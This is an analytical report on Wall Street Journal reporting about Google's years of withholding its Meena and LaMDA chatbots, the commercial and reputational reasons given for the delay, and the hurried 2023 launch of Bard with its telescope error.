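# Miles Kruppa's reporting on Google's response to ChatGPT and the launch of Bard

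## The reporter, the stories and what Google had at stake

Miles Kruppa is an American business journalist who covered Google for The Wall Street Journal from June 2022 until 2025. In the first half of 2023 he wrote or co-wrote several stories on how Google responded to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. He and his colleagues reported that Google had built a capable chatbot years earlier, kept it from the public, and then hurried out a chatbot called Bard. People attributed the long delay to worries about accuracy, bias, misuse, and Google's reputation and revenue. Holding back a working system on any of those grounds can be called "release caution". None of these worries were about AI causing a catastrophe, and Kruppa took no position on AI safety in his reporting.

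Kruppa covered finance before he covered Google. After an English degree at Rice University, he reported on hedge funds for Absolute Return, then on venture capital and startups for the Financial Times in San Francisco. The Journal's business editor announced that Kruppa would cover Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a staff note that appears in Roush (2022), *WSJ hires new reporters for corporate team*. He left for the technology news site The Information in April 2025, according to Roush (2025), *The Information hires Kruppa to cover AI*. According to his author page there, he covers the big investors in AI, including private equity and sovereign wealth funds. In the Google stories, too, he and his co-authors wrote far more about who blocked what, and who quit over it, than about how the software works.

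### Language models and ChatGPT

A large language model is a program that uses patterns in an enormous body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It continues a prompt piece by piece, adding each new piece to the text it uses to predict the next one. Developers first fit the model to the body of text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they then adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions instead of merely continuing a passage.

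Google's own researchers designed the Transformer, the type of neural network behind these programs, and published it in 2017. It compares each word in a passage with the others to determine which are relevant to the prediction. Earlier language networks mostly processed the words of a sentence in order. A Transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, so developers could train much bigger models on much more text. OpenAI built its GPT models on this design (the T stands for Transformer). Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors, later worked on the chatbot that Google did not release.

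OpenAI offered ChatGPT to the public as a free "research preview". The underlying model, from a series called GPT-3.5, had finished its training early in 2022. OpenAI (2022) explained that to make the model conversational, it first trained it on sample dialogues written by people who played both the user and the assistant. People then ranked alternative replies from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model on these rankings and tuned the chatbot to give replies that the second model rated highly. The company said it wanted users' feedback to find problems it did not yet know about, which was nearly the opposite of Google's approach.

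OpenAI also conceded that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI said the problem was hard to fix because the stage of training that used the rankings had no source of truth to check replies against, and because training the model to be more careful made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

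A fuller explanation came later, from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They showed that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none. Their argument starts from a sorting test. Half the statements in it are valid ones, drawn as the training text is drawn, and half are errors picked at random. The language model does the sorting: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They then proved that

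error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ

Here the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, V and E are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. They argue that δ is small after pretraining. V/E is also small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. When both are small, the model's error rate is at least about double its rate of sorting mistakes. It will make many such mistakes on birthdays because no pattern in the text separates a right date from a wrong one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

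Post-training reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them, and Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how developers grade their models. Most standard tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

Nobody at Google had that theory in 2022, but the behaviour was familiar. People who had used tools built on LaMDA, Google's unreleased chatbot model, told the Journal that the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. Kruppa co-wrote the March 2023 investigation that reported this, which is available in full as Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Such errors are more embarrassing for a company that people rely on to look things up than for a startup with little reputation to lose. Nico Grant and Cade Metz of The New York Times had made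 much the same point in December 2022, adding that chatbots could produce hate speech and answers biased against women and people of color.

### How search earns money

Google's other worry was commercial. In its annual filing for 2022, Alphabet reported revenue of $282.8 billion, divided as follows.

| Source of revenue, 2022 | Billions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search and other Google properties | 162.5 | 57% |
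| Advertising on other companies' sites and apps | 32.8 | 12% |
| YouTube advertising | 29.2 | 10% |
| App store, devices, subscriptions | 29.1 | 10% |
| Google Cloud | 26.3 | 9% |
| Other businesses and currency hedging | 3.0 | 1% |

The top line includes some revenue from Gmail, Maps and the app store, so 57% slightly overstates the share from search alone. Advertising of all kinds comes to 79%, though elsewhere in the filing Alphabet put it at "more than 80%", slightly higher than its own table shows. Search is also a better business for Google than placing ads on other companies' sites, because most of the money from those ads goes to the sites' owners.

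Google's search engine is free to use, but advertisers pay when someone clicks on one of the advertisements shown beside or above the ordinary links. Revenue is therefore roughly the number of paid clicks multiplied by the average price of a click. In 2022 paid clicks rose by 10% and the average price fell by 1%, which is consistent with the growth of about 9% in revenue from search and Google's other properties.

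A chatbot threatens the number of clicks on ads, because someone who gets a complete answer in a paragraph has less reason to look at a page of links. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, told Grant and Metz that Google had "a business model issue" because nobody would click on an advertisement if it answered every query perfectly. Awadallah was running a startup that built similar technology, so he had an interest in saying so, but the argument doesn't depend on his word. Google also needs other people's websites to have something to search, and a paragraph that condenses those sites deprives them of visitors. The Journal, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, reported that Google executives had said internally that AI answers had to include links to sources, partly to avoid upsetting the sites' owners.

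There were reasons to doubt that the damage would be quick or large. Google had been placing short direct answers above its links for years, and revenue had kept growing. Alphabet's filing presented this practice as progress beyond "the ten blue links". The filing's list of the kinds of competitor Alphabet faced ranges from other search engines to billboards and digital assistants, but doesn't include chatbots. Nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the technology publication Big Technology still thought the threat to Google's advertising was some way off because OpenAI had no serious advertising business. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported that Google's search revenue came in slightly below Wall Street's expectations in July 2026, although this doesn't mean that revenue fell.

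So the threat was real in principle but slow to arrive. Whether fear of it helped keep Google's chatbot from the public is disputed. At an antitrust trial in 2023, the US Justice Department argued that Google had held back its AI to protect its search monopoly, while Google's executives attributed the delay to caution about a powerful technology (Alba and Nylen, 2023).

### The stories

The coverage runs from January to July 2023.

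- 28 January: Google's effort to catch up with ChatGPT.
- 6 February: the announcement of Bard (a Journal story, not credited here to Kruppa).
- 7 March: "How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening", an investigation with Sam Schechner.
- March or early April: "Why Google Is Behind in the AI Race", an episode of the Journal's podcast, *The Journal*, with Kruppa as guest.
- 6 April: an interview with Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet.
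- 7 April: a second podcast episode, about that interview.
- April: the merger of two research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind.
- 20 July: the return of co-founder Sergey Brin to day-to-day work on AI, with Deepa Seetharaman.

Pixel Envy's blog post *Google’s Cautious Approach to Artificial Intelligence* credits the March investigation to Kruppa and Schechner, and a line at the foot of the investigation acknowledges a contribution from their colleague Sarah Krouse. The byline of the Bard story is unconfirmed, because RightsTech's *Google Opens ChatGPT Rival Bard for Testing, as AI War Heats Up* (2023) and ThePrint's *Google opens ChatGPT rival Bard for testing* both passed the story on without naming a reporter. Kruppa certainly conducted the Pichai interview, since the second podcast episode, The Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on How AI Could Change Search* (2023),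 introduces him as the interviewer.

The best-known scoop of the period came from The New York Times rather than Kruppa or the Journal. In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported there that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Citing an internal memo and an audio recording they had obtained, they wrote that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups inside the company to deal with the threat. The Journal was also not the first to report that Google's founders had become involved again. That news had emerged at the start of 2023, as 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin taking more active AI role at Google* (2023) noted. In July, Kruppa and Seetharaman's *Sergey Brin Is Back in the Trenches at Google* (2023) added detail about what Brin was doing there.

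### What the sourcing can establish

The March investigation draws on nearly all the kinds of evidence used in stories about the inside of a company, but most of its inside detail comes from people Kruppa and Schechner did not name. They identified these people only by how they knew things, as "people who heard the remarks", "people familiar with the efforts" or "people briefed on the matter". The wording matters because someone who heard a remark witnessed it, while someone briefed on a meeting may be passing on another person's version. The reporters know who their sources are and can compare their accounts, but readers have to trust that they did. When several such people agree, that is decent evidence that something happened, for instance that Pichai personally asked Shazeer and fellow researcher Daniel De Freitas to stay at Google. It is much weaker evidence of what an executive was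 thinking.

Two former employees spoke under their own names, so a reader can consider what each was in a position to know. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said Google's leaders had refused even a limited release because the program didn't meet the safety and fairness standards in the company's AI Principles, the rules for AI work that Google published in 2018. He could speak to that refusal firsthand, but not to what happened after he left. Blake Lemoine, an engineer, said Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022 but dropped the idea because of the controversy over his claim that the chatbot was sentient. Google had since fired him, and his account makes him the reason for the decision. The account may well be right, but the reporters cited nobody else for it.

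In a February 2023 email, Pichai told employees to "focus on building a great product and developing it responsibly". There is no reason to doubt the wording, but a chief executive who writes to an entire workforce can expect the message to leak. The email is therefore better evidence of what Pichai wanted people to hear than of his private reasoning.

Company replies are slanted, so they are most useful where they concede something. Google's spokesman told the Journal that a research prototype is a long way from a product safe for daily use, as one would expect a spokesman to say. He also said that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that Google had barred it from wider release for various reasons over the years. He didn't specify the reasons, but his statement confirms the story's central fact, which Google had less interest in confirming than anyone else.

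De Freitas and Shazeer declined to be interviewed. The account of their frustration comes mainly from colleagues and from a YouTube interview in which Shazeer said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

The investigation's most consequential claim is that years of controversy had left executives wary that a public demonstration could harm Google's reputation and its search-advertising business. Kruppa and Schechner attributed this to current and former employees and "others familiar with the company". They quoted no email or named executive to support the part about advertising. Nemade attributed the refusal he knew about to safety and fairness concerns, while Google said the chatbot was not ready.

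## 2013 to 2022: the chatbot Google did not release

Google worked on chatbots for years before its staff argued about releasing one. In their investigation of 7 March 2023, Kruppa and Schechner started the story in 2013. That year co-founder Larry Page, then chief executive, hired Ray Kurzweil, a computer scientist who had helped popularize the idea that machines would one day surpass human intelligence. Kurzweil worked on several chatbots at Google, including one called Danielle, which he based on a novel he was writing. In 2022 he co-wrote Google's paper on LaMDA.

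In 2018 a dispute over military work led Google to write rules for its AI. The company had a contract for Project Maven, a US Defense Department program that used AI to identify and track potential drone targets, such as cars. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to stop, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*, and the company dropped the project. On 7 June Pichai published the AI Principles, in which Google promised not to build AI for weapons but said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

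The principles list seven objectives, two of which bear directly on chatbots: AI should avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, and it should "be built and tested for safety". Pichai called the principles "concrete standards", but they set no test for products to pass. Google would go ahead where it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks, and two sensible executives could disagree about the same chatbot. The Next Web's *Google’s principles for developing AI aren’t good enough* (2018) complained that they left the company far too much wiggle room. Executives later cited these principles when they refused a release, so outsiders can't check the refusal against a fixed standard.

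### Meena

Around the same time, Daniel De Freitas, a Brazilian-born engineer who worked on YouTube, started building a chatbot as a side project. He had written his first chatbot at age nine, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*, a reprint of a Washington Post interview from October 2022. He called the new one Meena. Google kept it secret until January 2020, when he and his colleagues described it in a research paper. De Freitas, whose full surname is De Freitas Adiwardana, is the paper's first author, under the name Daniel Adiwardana.

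Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) reported in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* that Meena's training text contained 40 billion words from public social-media conversations, the same figure the Journal gave. The model had 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To measure how well it conversed, the researchers had people chat with it and judge whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that conversation or would have fitted dozens of others. The score is the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

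Judging replies on specificity as well as sense lowers the scores of evasive chatbots. On a set of fixed prompts, a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time but was never specific, so its average score was 35%. In free conversation, people scored 86% (97% for sense and 75% for specificity), Meena scored 79%, and two established chatbots, Cleverbot and Mitsuku, each scored 56%.

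Kruppa and Schechner opened their story with a program that could "confidently debate philosophy" and improvise puns about cows and horses. Both match sample conversations in the Meena paper that the researchers said they had cherry-picked. The philosophy debate is only a few lines long, and for part of it Meena turns the user's question around. The pun is more impressive. After telling a user that a cow had studied "bovine sciences" at Harvard, Meena added that horses go to "Hayvard", and the researchers couldn't find the joke in the training data.

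The Meena paper also includes failures. About a third of conversations with the basic version became repetitive toward the end. In one of the worst, a user who had mentioned feeling depressed asked for a lame joke and soon got one about a scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field". Meena then reused the punchline for a chicken, a mouse and finally the user. The 79% score came from an improved version that had a rule against repetition and a filter for toxic replies.

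The team wanted to let outsiders try Meena, at least in a limited way. A company blog post from the time supports what Nemade, another of the paper's authors, said about the refusal. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that they were not releasing a demonstration outside Google because of safety and bias challenges. They added that Google might make the model itself available in the coming months to help research. De Freitas, cited here as Adiwardana, had therefore signed the announcement that there would be no demonstration, though he was soon pressing for a release. The post may not give his private opinion, since he was writing on a company blog, but it shows that Google gave this reason three years before the Journal's story, when it did not yet have ChatGPT's success to explain away.

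Google was not unusual in withholding its model in 2020. OpenAI had at first kept its comparable model, GPT-2, from the public because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text, although it gave researchers a version.

### LaMDA and the departures

Noam Shazeer joined the project after the Meena paper, in which the researchers thanked him but didn't list him as an author. In *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (2023), a public conversation with the investor Wang, Shazeer recalled finding De Freitas's "20% project" (Google's name for employees' work on their own ideas) and thinking it was really good. They moved it to much larger models, and it became an "internal viral sensation".

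Kruppa and Schechner wrote that the team also renamed the chatbot LaMDA. In a fuller transcript of the same conversation, *Universally Accessible Intelligence with Character.ai's Noam Shazeer* (2023), Shazeer says that Google "forcibly renamed it" over "some sort of social justice thing". He didn't explain the remark, and the transcript is rough (it has "20th project" for "20% project").

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas, Shazeer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest LaMDA model had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and was trained on 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times as many. The Journal described De Freitas and Shazeer's chatbot as built on technology "more powerful than anything else available at the time", which is probably too strong. Meena was bigger than GPT-2, but by 2020 OpenAI had GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Thoppilan and colleagues estimated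 that training LaMDA took slightly more computation than training GPT-3, but they compared LaMDA with people and with its own untuned version, not with GPT-3.

Starting in 2020, De Freitas and Shazeer also looked for ways to put LaMDA into Google Assistant, the voice assistant that more than 500 million people used every month. People familiar with the efforts told the Journal that the Assistant team tested LaMDA by having it answer users' questions, but that executives stopped short of a public demonstration.

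In May 2021, instead of releasing the chatbot, Google presented it through recorded conversations. Pichai played two at the company's annual conference, with LaMDA taking the part of Pluto in one and a paper airplane in the other. The Next Web (2021) reported that the airplane called its interlocutor "my good friend" and Pluto complained of being under-appreciated. People briefed on the matter told the Journal that researchers had prepared the examples only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai. In the accompanying announcement, *LaMDA*, Google warned that language models can absorb biases, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information, and said the most important question about its technologies was whether they adhered to its AI Principles. 9to5Google noted that LaMDA was not yet in any product, though Google hoped to use it in Assistant, Search and its office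 software.

By then De Freitas and Shazeer were losing patience. Pichai asked them to stay but didn't promise to release LaMDA. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies that November. Its service, Character.ai, lets users talk to chatbots that play famous people or stock characters. Their motive is one of the better-documented parts of the story. Five months before the investigation, they had told the Washington Post that they left to get the technology into as many hands as possible, and Shazeer later said publicly that he was frustrated he couldn't launch at Google.

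### How safe and accurate LaMDA was

Google published its measurements of LaMDA in January 2022, soon after the pair left. The measurements are now a historical record of an early system, but they are the best available check on whether executives had good reason to worry.

LaMDA first generates several candidate replies. It estimates how likely each is to be safe and discards those that fall below a threshold. It then ranks the rest by

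3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the model's estimate of the probability that human judges would give the reply that label. The model can also send queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, then rewrite its draft to fit the results. In one example the draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was active long before her first solo shows. The search turned up no support for this, so the final reply dropped the claim and mentioned, with a link, that she had practiced Japanese flower arrangement.

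Thoppilan and colleagues used examples that paid workers had written or labeled to teach the model to do all this. For safety, the workers held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, and in some they deliberately tried to make it misbehave. Other workers marked replies that broke rules derived from the AI Principles. This is how the largest model scored before and after the extra training.

| Share of replies that were… | Before | After |
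|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 25.7% |
| Safe | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Supported by a reliable source (factual replies only) | 57.9% | 73.2% |

Even after the extra training, about one reply in 21 was unsafe, and judges could find no support for more than a quarter of the replies that made factual claims. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, and Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) write in *LaMDA* that Google had made the safety and factual tests especially difficult. An ordinary user would presumably have seen fewer failures. But with hundreds of millions of users, even rare failures would happen every day, and the researchers admitted that their testers mostly found common problems and missed rarer ones.

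Making the model bigger did little for safety. Going from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised the safety score from 84.8% to 88%, and the extra training raised it by more than twice as much. Shazeer has said he came to think that "the biggest thing is just scale". That was a sound judgment about the quality of conversation, but scale alone would not have resolved the executives' objection.

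LaMDA's mistakes could also be hard to spot. A user asked when the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had landed on the moon. LaMDA twice replied, correctly, that he hadn't, but a few lines later it stated that he had brought back moon rocks. The novelist Robin Sloan tried one of Google's experimental AI tools and told Fortune (2023) that such systems raise expectations and then disappoint "in a thousand little ways".

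### The reasons for holding back

Concern about safety and fairness is the best-supported explanation for why Google did not release the chatbot. Nemade gave this reason, as did Google in a 2020 post, and unnamed people described at least one refusal on the same ground. But it is well documented only up to 2020, when Nemade stopped working on the chatbot. It is also a weak reason to refuse De Freitas and Shazeer's most modest request, access for outside researchers, who might have found some of the failures that Google's own testers missed.

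There is better evidence that inaccuracy was a problem than that it was the reason Google did not release the chatbot. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, told the Journal on the record that a language model is a bit like a child who makes up an answer because one seems to be expected. But Kruppa and Schechner cited nobody who said that executives had turned down a particular request because LaMDA got facts wrong. How much accuracy should have mattered also depends on the product. Shazeer later said that for a chatbot friend, making things up is "a feature", and Character.ai warned users at the top of every chat that everything its characters said was invented. But he and De Freitas had told colleagues at Google that chatbots would revolutionize search, where making up answers is a fault.

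Concern about its reputation is a plausible reason for Google's caution throughout, but the disputes behind that concern came at different times and can't explain the same decisions. Some employees were already nervous because of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Adolf Hitler. That was well before the decision on Meena in January 2020, while the dispute over Timnit Gebru came almost a year after it. Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said in late 2020 that the company had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and then complaining to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research wasn't rigorous enough. Thoppilan and colleagues nonetheless cited the paper in their own discussion of bias. In May 2021, a week before Pichai's demonstration, Google promised to double the size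 of its AI ethics group.

Google put Blake Lemoine, who had been testing LaMDA for safety, on leave in June 2022 after he published transcripts of his conversations with it, according to *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (Prater, 2022). De Freitas and Shazeer had left months earlier, so Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient could have affected at most the release that he says Google was considering for May 2022, and only if the argument inside the company had started before the public one. Thoppilan and colleagues had warned that January that people tend to treat humanlike chatbots as human even when they know they are not. After Google fired him, Lemoine said that LaMDA was prejudiced against some races and religions, according to Fortune (2022), so he shared the fairness concerns of the executives who had held it back.

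Shazeer has since backed the general point about reputation on the record, saying there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". He was running a competing startup at the time, so Google's caution was a useful selling point for him, but he had also been in a position to know about it.

The evidence for the advertising motive is thinner because it comes from unnamed people who described executives' general worries, not what anyone said when refusing a release. Nemade and Shazeer didn't mention advertising in their public accounts, even though both had left Google by then, but executives could have worried about it without telling the engineers. Alba and Nylen reported that Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran search, later testified that Google had kept the technology "behind the covers" while developing it, but his testimony confirms only the delay, not the motive.

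The worry about publishers' traffic explains even less of the delay. Raghavan said publicly in February 2023 that Google had been careful about "ecosystem concerns", but he and the Journal's one unnamed source on the subject were talking about how AI answers should appear in search results. Neither said the worry had kept Meena or LaMDA from the public. Google didn't act on it very consistently either. The AI answers it showed in search that month had no links to sources, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*.

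### Google's reply and Bing's bad month

Google distinguished between a research prototype and a safe product, and told the Journal that it had to be more thoughtful than smaller startups. LaMDA's developers had made a similar distinction in 2022, when they called their system a recipe that might eventually lead to "production-ready versions". But Google also said that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that because there was so much excitement about chatbots, it now wanted to put Bard in front of testers even if it wasn't perfect.

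Kruppa and Schechner acknowledged that Google's caution "could prove to be prudent". They cited the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing, using OpenAI's technology. In February 2023 users reported inaccurate answers and disturbing conversations, and Microsoft called the product a work in progress and limited the length of chats. These problems show that the dangers were real for a company with a search engine and a reputation, but they are weaker evidence that waiting was the right choice. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay altogether, but it adjusted the Bing chatbot within weeks. Google's years of waiting also didn't prevent a factual error in its own preview of Bard that February.

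Commentators interpreted the story differently. Mogg, in *Google missed big chance with ChatGPT-like tech, report claims*, saw a golden opportunity lost to an "overly cautious attitude" among Google's leaders, and left out Google's reply and Bing's troubles. The Wall Street Journal leaned the same way when it promoted *Why Google Is Behind in the AI Race*, its podcast episode with Kruppa. Pixel Envy guessed that Google's management was "feeling somewhat vindicated" by Microsoft's retreat, and pointed out that people had wrongly predicted victory for Microsoft products many times before. Search Engine Land suggested that Google's leaders may have thought the chatbot was less ready than its inventors did.

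That last reading fits the LaMDA results best, at least for a product that people would use to look things up. It doesn't explain why Google also refused access to outside researchers. The story has become simpler with retelling. When Futurism reported in 2026 that Shazeer had left Google a second time, it cited the Journal on his first departure and mentioned only safety.

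## November 2022 to March 2023: alarm inside Google and the launch of Bard

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had a comparable chatbot but had let only a few outsiders try it. In "Google's AI Now Plays Catch-Up To Newbies" (28 January 2023), Kruppa reported that employees were asking whether Google had missed its chance, frustrated researchers were leaving, and executives had begun to speed up the review and release of AI programs.

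CNBC reported on an early December staff meeting at Google within days, well before Kruppa did, in an article that Newsio (2022) reprinted. Employees at the meeting asked whether ChatGPT's success was "a missed opportunity for Google", since the company had had LaMDA for a while. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the longtime head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had similar technology but that its mistakes would have more serious consequences, because people have to trust the answers they get from Google. Dean said the company had much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and was moving more conservatively. He said the models "can make stuff up", and joked that one might tell you elephants lay the largest eggs. For products like search he worried most about factual errors, and for other uses about bias, toxicity and safety.

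Dean's answer is useful because he was a senior executive and named inaccuracy as a reason for holding back. But he was speaking after the fact, to employees who feared a startup had beaten them, and he didn't explain the decisions of 2020 or 2021. OpenAI could be more relaxed about inaccuracy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that month that it was "a mistake" to rely on ChatGPT for anything important, and Google could hardly say the same of its search engine.

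Dean also told the meeting that the technology was not yet ready for a broad release. Google announced Bard, which was built on that technology, two months later.

### The announcement

Pichai (2023) introduced Bard on 6 February in *An important next step on our AI journey*, writing that it would go to "trusted testers" first and to the public in the coming weeks. Bard ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA that needed much less computing power, so Google could serve more users and collect more feedback. The smaller size did not necessarily make Bard less safe, because model size had made little difference in LaMDA's safety tests.

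The Journal's story that day, which ThePrint summarized at length, described the announcement alongside recent news from Microsoft. In January Microsoft had said it would invest billions of dollars in OpenAI and build the startup's technology into its products, including Bing. Investors then complained that Google was too slow to release its own AI tools, and some of Google's researchers agreed. The Journal had also seen an email in which Pichai told employees they would all get Bard the following week for a "company-wide dogfood", tech-industry slang for testing your own product.

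Google's executives suggested that they had been careful rather than slow, saying they had to check new tools for bias and guard against misuse. The Journal noted that many academics shared those concerns. The executives' claim fits Google's handling of Meena and LaMDA, but it fits February 2023 less well, because the Journal reported in the same story that executives had recently sped up their reviews and assigned teams of engineers to find uses for AI in search.

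Microsoft was holding an event the next day, and most people expected it to show a version of Bing with a chatbot. Slashdot's *Google Employees Criticize CEO For 'Rushed, Botched' Announcement of GPT Competitor Bard*, which excerpts another CNBC report, describes Google as getting ahead of that event. The timing was probably not a coincidence, but Google was also under pressure from an earlier promise. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reports that Pichai had promised on an earnings call the week before that Google would release its latest AI "very soon", so Microsoft's event may have affected the date of the announcement more than the decision to make one.

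### The telescope error

Google promoted Bard with a short animation in which a user asked which discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they could share with a nine-year-old. Bard replied that, among other things, the telescope had taken the "very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system". This was false, because the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, 17 years before Webb's launch. Reuters was the first to report the mistake, on 8 February, and noted that it surfaced just before Google presented Bard at an event in Paris (Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*).

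Alphabet's shares fell about 8% that day, and as much as 9% at their lowest, which cut the company's market value by roughly $100 billion. Bove (2023), in *A robot's $100 billion error*, attributed the drop to the telescope answer. Coulter and Bensinger gave a second cause, investors' disappointment that Google didn't say at the Paris event how or when it would put Bard into search. Microsoft had shown a new Bing with a built-in chatbot the day before. One day's trading isn't enough to separate the two effects. The shares had risen 15% since the start of the year, so they were still up about 6% after the fall.

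Google chose both the question and the answer for its advertisement. Olson (2023) noted in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* that people on social media pointed out the company could have caught the mistake by Googling it. The error is therefore good evidence that Google prepared the announcement carelessly, and probably in a hurry. It is weaker evidence about the standard Google would apply to a public release, because only testers could use Bard at that point. Google's spokesperson said the mistake showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting that week.

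Employees were harsher, calling the announcement "rushed", "botched" and "un-Googley" on Memegen, an internal forum for jokes and complaints. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, also thought Google's scramble to catch up had led to a rushed announcement and an embarrassing mistake. These were all criticisms of the announcement, which employees could make without knowing how Google had built or tested the chatbot.

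### From testers to the public

On 15 February Pichai asked every employee to spend two to four hours that week testing Bard, according to Business Insider. He also told them that being first doesn't always mean being best, CMSWire reported.

Some employees were still unconvinced at a staff meeting on 2 March, according to a CNBC report recounted in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023). One wrote that launching AI seemed like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai disagreed, saying Google had worked on AI for a long time. Another employee asked what had gone wrong with the "demoralizing" first demonstration. Jack Krawczyk, who led work on the product, replied that "Bard has not launched" and that Google was only testing it.

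A third employee asked why Google saw search as the first big use for programs that are bad at sticking to facts. "Bard is not search," Krawczyk answered. He described it as a creative companion, though he admitted that Google couldn't stop people from using it like a search engine. This was a change of emphasis from February, when Google's advertisement showed Bard answering a factual question, the kind people type into search.

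Google opened a waitlist for Bard in the United States and the United Kingdom on 21 March. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Google vice presidents Hsiao and Collins (2023) called it "an early experiment" and a complement to search. Bard had its own website, and a button under its answers let people check them with an ordinary Google search. Google also capped the number of exchanges in a conversation, as Microsoft had done after problems with Bing's chatbot. Hsiao and Collins warned that Bard could present false information confidently, citing their own test, in which it got the scientific name of a houseplant wrong. Pichai told employees in a memo that day that "things will go wrong," according to Fortune (2023).

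They also wrote that getting feedback from more people was the next critical step in improving Bard. OpenAI had given much the same reason for releasing ChatGPT, so by March Google had accepted OpenAI's argument that a company finds a chatbot's faults by letting the public use it.

In its story on the waitlist, the Journal wrote that Google had been slower than its rivals "partly out of caution" about the effect on its search-advertising business. ETCentric's *Google Takes Its Bard Search Bot Public, a Rival to ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the sentence, which cites no source. The Journal states the claim more confidently here than Kruppa and Schechner stated a similar one in their investigation two weeks earlier, but adds no new evidence.

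### How far "rushed" is the right word

| Date | Google | OpenAI and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| Early December | Employees ask about a missed opportunity | |
| January 2023 | Executives speed up AI reviews | Microsoft announces a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI |
| 6 February | Pichai announces Bard for selected testers | |
| 7 February | | Microsoft presents the new Bing |
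| 8 February | Paris event; Reuters reports the telescope error | |
| 15 February | Pichai asks all employees to test Bard | |
| Mid-March | | Microsoft opens Bing's chatbot to everyone |
| 21 March | Waitlist opens in the US and UK | |

Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT's release and opened it to the public after 111 days. It had given the team 100 days to build a competitor, according to Quartz, which drew on a later Wired article based on interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. Sissie Hsiao, one of the two vice presidents who announced the waitlist, told Wired that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast". Victor reported in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers used "Bard speed" to mean moving much faster than usual. An employee working on AI told Fortune (2023) in February that Google had accelerated its project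 timelines and was "trying to respond super quickly".

There is little doubt that Google hurried, but it was hurrying to turn an existing model into a product. Pichai had demonstrated LaMDA 22 months before the waitlist opened, and its developers had spent a long time measuring its faults. "Rushed" describes the announcement better than the public opening. Google made the announcement a day before a rival's event and illustrated it with an error it had not caught. The public opening came six weeks later, after Google had asked its whole staff to test the chatbot.

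### Whether Google lowered its standards

Kruppa reported in January that Google was reviewing products faster, and the Journal repeated this in February. Other newspapers reported that Google had also decided to accept more risk. A company can speed up its reviews without lowering its standards, although reviewers with less time may miss more.

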